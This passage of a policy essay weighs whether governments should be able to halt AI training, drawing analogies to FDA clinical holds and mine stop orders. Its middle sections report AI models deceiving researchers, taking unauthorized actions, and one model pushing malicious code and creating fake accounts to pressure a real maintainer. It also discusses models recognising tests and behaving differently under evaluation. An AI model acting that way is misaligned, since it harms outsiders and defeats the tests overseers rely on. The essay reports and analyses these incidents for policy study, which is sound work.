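Sensors closer to the chips give more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power used by a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. They could separate training from running a finished model and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings. They also disguised training in four ways, and a detector strengthened against such tricks caught at least 99% of it in three of them. But fitting and protecting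 probes on 100,000 chips would take much more work than putting one meter on a building's power supply.

The ideal might be a chip that securely reported its own use. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues judged that no working prototype of such a chip existed, but that there was no technical obstacle to periodic inspections of data centres. Scher and colleagues expected that developing secure chips would take another two to five years. For now, an authority would have to combine meters, records and people.

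### Evaluators inside the company

The most direct way to check a partial halt would be to give an evaluator an employee's access. The evaluator could then get information that a meter can't provide, by looking at the list of jobs running on the chips, seeing when someone last changed a checkpoint and asking an engineer what a job was for.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave access of this kind to six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a September post in which Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations.

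Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR has no such power, so it could report that a developer had secretly resumed a run but could not make the developer stop.

Karpf is right that evaluators cannot replace a regulator, but they could give it information it usually lacks. A law would have to let them report a suspected breach directly to the regulator without the company's approval, prevent the company from removing them for doing so, and give them access to every cluster the company used. Otherwise, a company might limit their access just when it had something to hide. Amodei wants Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and writes that an agreement called the White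 House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

### Two voluntary stops

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due out in October, with large improvements in working without human help. In internal tests, it had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it was given (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

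OpenAI stopped a release, not a training run. Customers could see that the model had not been released, but not whether staff were using it or whether OpenAI was training another model from the same weights. Outsiders also had to rely on the company and press reports for the test results. The decision was still informative, because OpenAI gave up a product that was weeks from launch and admitted that the product was not good enough.

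Anthropic stopped earlier in the process. On November 30, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pre-training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

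Nolan also reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to other news, but they evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. Leaving 100,000 B200s idle for the six weeks would have cost about $960 million. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) noted that the delay did not apply to the rest of Anthropic's research and development, so the company probably lost much less.

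Outsiders had almost no way to confirm that anything had stopped. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pre-training and moved its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That offers some protection, but only if an employee knows the original schedule and is willing to speak.

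A power meter could not have shown whether a run had been delayed, since its readings would be the same if nobody had planned to start the run yet. Evidence of a delay would have to be a plan made beforehand with a November start date, such as a chip reservation or a notice to a regulator. METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to see such records, but the public cannot.

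## The argument from drugs and workplaces to AI, premise by premise

People have compared AI with medicines for some time. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell put the question in the title of a 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI?* In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug", according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay that opposes the idea. Hassett was talking about release. An argument for a power to halt training would go like this:

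1. Stop powers over drug trials and dangerous work prevent serious harm at a tolerable cost.
2. They do so because of features that we can identify.
3. AI training shares those features, or the law could supply them.
4. Governments should therefore have a similar power over AI training.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. For example, someone could accept that mine inspectors save lives and still doubt that anything about mines applies to data centres.

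### Do stop orders prevent harm at a tolerable cost?

A stop order at an unsupported trench clearly protects the crew, who cannot be buried once they have climbed out, and the supports arrive within hours. It is harder to say how often the order is needed, because most employers would probably heed a warning. The Californian trial of random inspections does not show how often, because it did not test stop orders separately.

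The benefit of a clinical hold is harder to see. If a trial never starts, nobody learns what the drug would have done to the volunteers. Juno's cancer trial gives some evidence, though it is only one case. Two more patients died after the FDA lifted its first hold, and keeping the hold in place would presumably have saved them.

Critics concentrate on the harm that delays cause. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points to propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA first approved three years after Europe and did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978. It cites expert estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials get the blame when a drug does unexpected harm, but nobody blames them for an "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting. If that is right, officials will use their power to stop things too often.

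Those deaths came from slow approvals. A slow official does less damage under a stop power, because work continues until the agency acts. But once a hold is in place, the same fear of blame could keep officials from lifting it.

The claim that stop orders do more good than harm is therefore best supported where the danger is plain and the stop is short. A halt to AI training would be more like a clinical hold. According to the essay, AI models "come and go" in 10 to 15 months, so a three-month halt would use up a fifth to a third of a model's useful life. But customers would usually still have the previous model, while some patients have no substitute for a missing drug.

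### Why the older powers work

Five features seem to explain the success of the older powers, though none of those powers has all five in full.

| Feature | Drug trials | Mines and factories | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hazard that someone can observe | In laboratory tests and patients' reactions | Usually, by eye or with an instrument | Only through tests, which can mislead |
| A duty to submit data first | Yes | Rarely | In the EU, notice of very large runs |
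| Harm that ends when the activity ends | Mostly | Mostly, except for slow diseases | No, because the weights remain |
| A stop that contains the hazard | Yes | Yes | Only if nobody else builds the same thing |
| A competent reviewer | Specialists in that kind of drug | Inspectors who know the industry | A few, some of whom work in secret |

Observation and paperwork can partly replace each other. A factory inspector needs little paperwork because an unguarded blade is in plain view. The FDA needs a long application because it cannot tell whether a new compound is safe by looking at it, and an untrained model is more like the compound than the blade.

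Past failures suggest these features matter. The FDA could have stopped Jesse Gelsinger's trial but lacked the data. In Juno's case, it had the data but accepted the wrong explanation. Upper Big Branch is a harder case, because inspectors could see the hazards and each order controlled the hazard it named, yet 29 miners died.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) offers another explanation for the FDA's success: a company cannot sell a drug without the agency's approval. Doctors and insurers provide a second check, since they can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug that regulators have approved. Sarepta's quick retreat fits this explanation. The FDA's stop power might therefore be weaker if copied without its approval power.

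### Can anyone see the danger in a model?

A mine inspector can measure methane by holding a detector up to the roof, but an AI model's dangers show mainly in its behaviour, and testers cannot be sure that it behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's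 incident* (2026).

Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation to see whether better information would have changed the outcome. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, to show that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

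In that experiment, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would do harm, so interviewing them would have wrongly reassured a regulator.

The seventh model, Opus 5.5, behaved much better. Järviniemi and colleagues thought this might be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement in newer models comes from better training rather than awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The investigators left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

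Models are getting better at telling tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of both and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each developer's closed models, the newest did best.

Models also seem to act on their recognition that they are being tested. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, this awareness shaped a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that the company did not estimate how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. Training can also make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation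 Differential* (2026) notes that when OpenAI trained models not to scheme, the models schemed less in tests but also became more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from that awareness.

Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognize the test half the time and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only 40% of them, and the chance rises to about 6%. If they recognize it 90% of the time, the chance is about 9%, close to the 10% before testing, so the regulator has learned almost nothing from the test.

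When a model may know it is being tested, a failed test keeps more of its value than a pass does. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, even though a model might misbehave only because it has correctly worked out that nobody real is involved. They have good reason, since Mythos 5 was wrong about which people were simulated. A regulator could therefore reasonably halt a run after a failed test, but a pass on the same test would be weak grounds for letting the run resume. No law can change that, though a law could fund better tests and give testers access to a model's internal workings.

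### What a duty to file could add

The lack of a duty to submit data before training is the easiest gap for a law to close. Amodei's principles for legislation include a risk assessment each time a company begins training a new frontier model or using it internally. A filing could describe the planned computation, the security around the weights and the results of tests on earlier or smaller models. Those tests would serve roughly the same purpose as animal studies of a drug.

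It would still be a much vaguer document than a drug application, which names a disease and a dose. The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA's methods fit finished AI applications well, because someone can check whether a product does what it is meant to do, but fit general-purpose base models badly, because nobody can list all the possible harms in advance.

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei responds by proposing to limit the assessment to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. This makes a filing manageable but leaves out dangers nobody has thought of. He also concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and says this is why Anthropic asked only for transparency in 2023 and 2024.

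However, waiting for the science to mature may be a mistake. AI Now Institute points out that drug companies did much of their research into how medicines work because the FDA demanded it. On this view, regulation partly produced the list of required information that makes clinical holds workable. *Certified Safe* (2024), which is in favour of considering approval rules for advanced AI, takes a middle position and recommends several steps that governments should pursue seriously before they apply them to frontier models.

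A filing also contains only what the developer knows. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems during a test that its operators wrongly believed was cut off from the internet. Anthropic found this out in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant set, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Researchers in Gelsinger's trial knew about the earlier liver reactions and carried on, but an AI developer could fail to report a danger because it hadn't found the evidence in its logs.

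### What a stop would leave behind

A developer or a thief can still use a half-trained model after training stops, whereas a drug on hold has no effect while it sits in a locked refrigerator. A well-drafted order could remove much of this risk by covering saved checkpoints as well as the training run, but not if the weights had already leaked.

Rivals are a bigger problem. When the FDA halts trials of one company's drug, probably no other company is giving patients the same compound. If a government halts one AI developer, another may build a model with the same abilities a few months later. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". In May 2026 David Sacks predicted that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. He argued that the United States should strengthen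 its computer systems instead of constraining its companies (Görgen, 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*).

How much this weakens the case depends on the harm. If a model is attacking a software maintainer, stopping that model ends the attack, whatever developers in China do. If officials want to prevent anyone from having an ability, stopping one developer may only delay its spread. A law could bind every developer in one country equally, but not developers abroad. Under the decision rule for stop orders, those developers reduce the share of the harm that a stop averts.

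### Who bears the risk, and who pays for the stop

Patients in drug trials sign consent forms, and miners know that mines are dangerous, but the maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted had not agreed to any risk. Outsiders like this maintainer cannot protect themselves by declining to take part, which strengthens the case for giving someone else the power to stop the activity.

It also makes the decision harder. When the FDA asks whether a risk is reasonable, it can weigh the risk to a patient against the possible benefit to the same patient. With AI, the benefit may go to the developer and its customers while the risk falls on people who have never used the model. The AI Now Institute draws a similar distinction between the organizations that use an AI system and the people they use it on.

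A law could give some of these people a voice, as American miners' representatives can appeal a decision to end a withdrawal order. Including everyone would be much harder. Görgen, a Brazilian government policy specialist, points out that Washington's standards would affect people in São Paulo, Mumbai and Lagos whom nobody had consulted.

Stopping a model that is already in use can hurt outsiders too. Califano gave phenformin patients 90 days to change treatments, while Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours. Londoño notes that such uncertainty can disrupt businesses worldwide that rely on these products. An order could allow time to wind down or exempt essential users such as hospitals, but the danger would then last longer. This is a reason to stop a model during training, when nobody yet depends on it.

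### Who would judge, and on what evidence?

The FDA is a civilian agency that takes public comments on its rules and has to defend its decisions in court. Görgen contrasts this with a draft executive order of May 2026, which would have had the National Security Agency run classified evaluations of AI models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the closest thing the US has to a civilian reviewer of AI models. By May 2026 it had nominally completed 40 pre-release evaluations, but it announced new agreements with three developers and deleted the details from its website within days.

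Görgen's objection is about purpose as well as openness, since an intelligence agency's job is to protect one country and it may see uses for a dangerous model. But some secrecy is practical, because publishing the details of a working jailbreak would help attackers repeat it, a risk that doesn't arise when the FDA publishes a letter about liver damage.

Legislation could narrow this gap by requiring officials to give the developer a written account in confidence and letting a judge read the rest in private. Independent scientists still could not check the evidence the way they can check a published drug trial. In June 2026, Anthropic could answer the government only because it obtained Amazon's report.

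A separate worry is whether the regulator would be competent to test models safely. The agents that attacked outsiders in July were being tested by a government institute, UK AISI, which routinely allowed internet access at the time. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, because the institute wanted to find out what the models could do. Unlike an FDA reviewer, who does not directly poison anyone by misreading a file, a reviewer of AI models has to handle the hazard itself, so a law that created a stop power would also have to set safety rules for the regulator. To its credit, AISI disclosed the incident and published a long analysis of it.

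### The case for a power to block

Amodei puts today's AI in the same class as cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. In June he proposed letting government block or reverse a release. By November he wanted this power to cover training and internal use as well, subject to "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted by Lifland).

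His best argument is that a company that slows down alone bears the whole burden and may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. He concludes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

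The AI Now Institute gives a different reason for acting early. A company is most likely to comply before its product goes on sale, when it still wants the regulator's permission to sell it. Once a drug is in commercial use, the FDA's ability to act drops sharply. However, the institute does not endorse a new AI agency, and its doubts about evaluating base models apply even more strongly to a model that does not yet exist.

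### Capture, politics and delay

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that compliance is a fixed cost that a large developer with one family of models can afford, but a business that makes many small custom models cannot.

A law could use thresholds for computing power or revenue to exempt small developers, as several proposals do. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. Each threshold that protects a start-up therefore leaves some risk unregulated. Sacks's argument applies less strongly to a stop power than to licensing, since a company pays little until it receives an order. The fixed costs would come from the filing duty that would make the power useful.

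Supporters of regulation also fear that the industry will capture it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself when Amodei wants to slow a race that his own company is winning. That is a reason to keep developers from writing the law, but it does not show that the law would be a bad one.

Sacks instead proposes that the companies slow down voluntarily. He told them that the easiest course was to "agree not to build it", without asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under his proposal, product liability and market pressure would provide the remaining restraint. Europe will soon test part of this idea. From December 9, 2026, its product liability rules will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim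 need not prove carelessness.

An advantage of liability is that no official has to predict which model is dangerous. But it depends on a victim having a loss to claim for. The attack in the Mythos 5 incident failed, so there was little to sue over, although a regulator would have learned a great deal from it. And no company could pay for a large enough disaster. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting regulation "in addition to" liability. Sacks publicly justified the June order against Anthropic, so he seems to object more to a standing approval process than to emergency stops.

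Londoño objects on political grounds that an official who can block a model can punish a company the government dislikes, and that the temptation is greater because AI produces speech. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* goes further and suggests that requiring approval for such tools could be an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. The June order makes the political worry hard to dismiss. But Londoño wants Congress to set clear limits on significant risks and subject regulators to oversight, which is an argument against improvised power like the kind the government used in June, when it had no stop law.

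### Regular assessment inside companies

Helen Toner proposes assessing each company's most capable models every quarter, instead of relying on checks before release. This would also cover models that a company never launches, which she points out can still leak or be misused by staff.

Toner also told Axios that she wants audits backed by legal liability and a technically capable agency that engages deeply with companies. Her proposal would supply much of the evidence that a regulator with only a stop power would lack. But an eight-week training run could start and finish between two assessments, and someone would still need authority to act on a bad result. Regular assessment therefore works better alongside a stop power than in place of one.

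### Stopping one company may not be enough

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports a government power to block training and internal use, though it expects "many huge problems" and doubts that the power would be enough. It thinks officials cannot avoid contested judgements given the current science of risk assessment, but that leaving those judgements to the companies would be worse.

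Lifland, writing for the group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, while the American lead over China is much shorter. The group forecasts that even Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. It would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

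This is the strongest challenge to relying on orders against single companies, if one accepts the group's view that safety is many years away. Amodei does not accept it, and thinks careful development can make the risks very small. But even the group's plan needs something like a stop power, because a government that promised another country that it would halt AI development would have to be able to halt its own developers.
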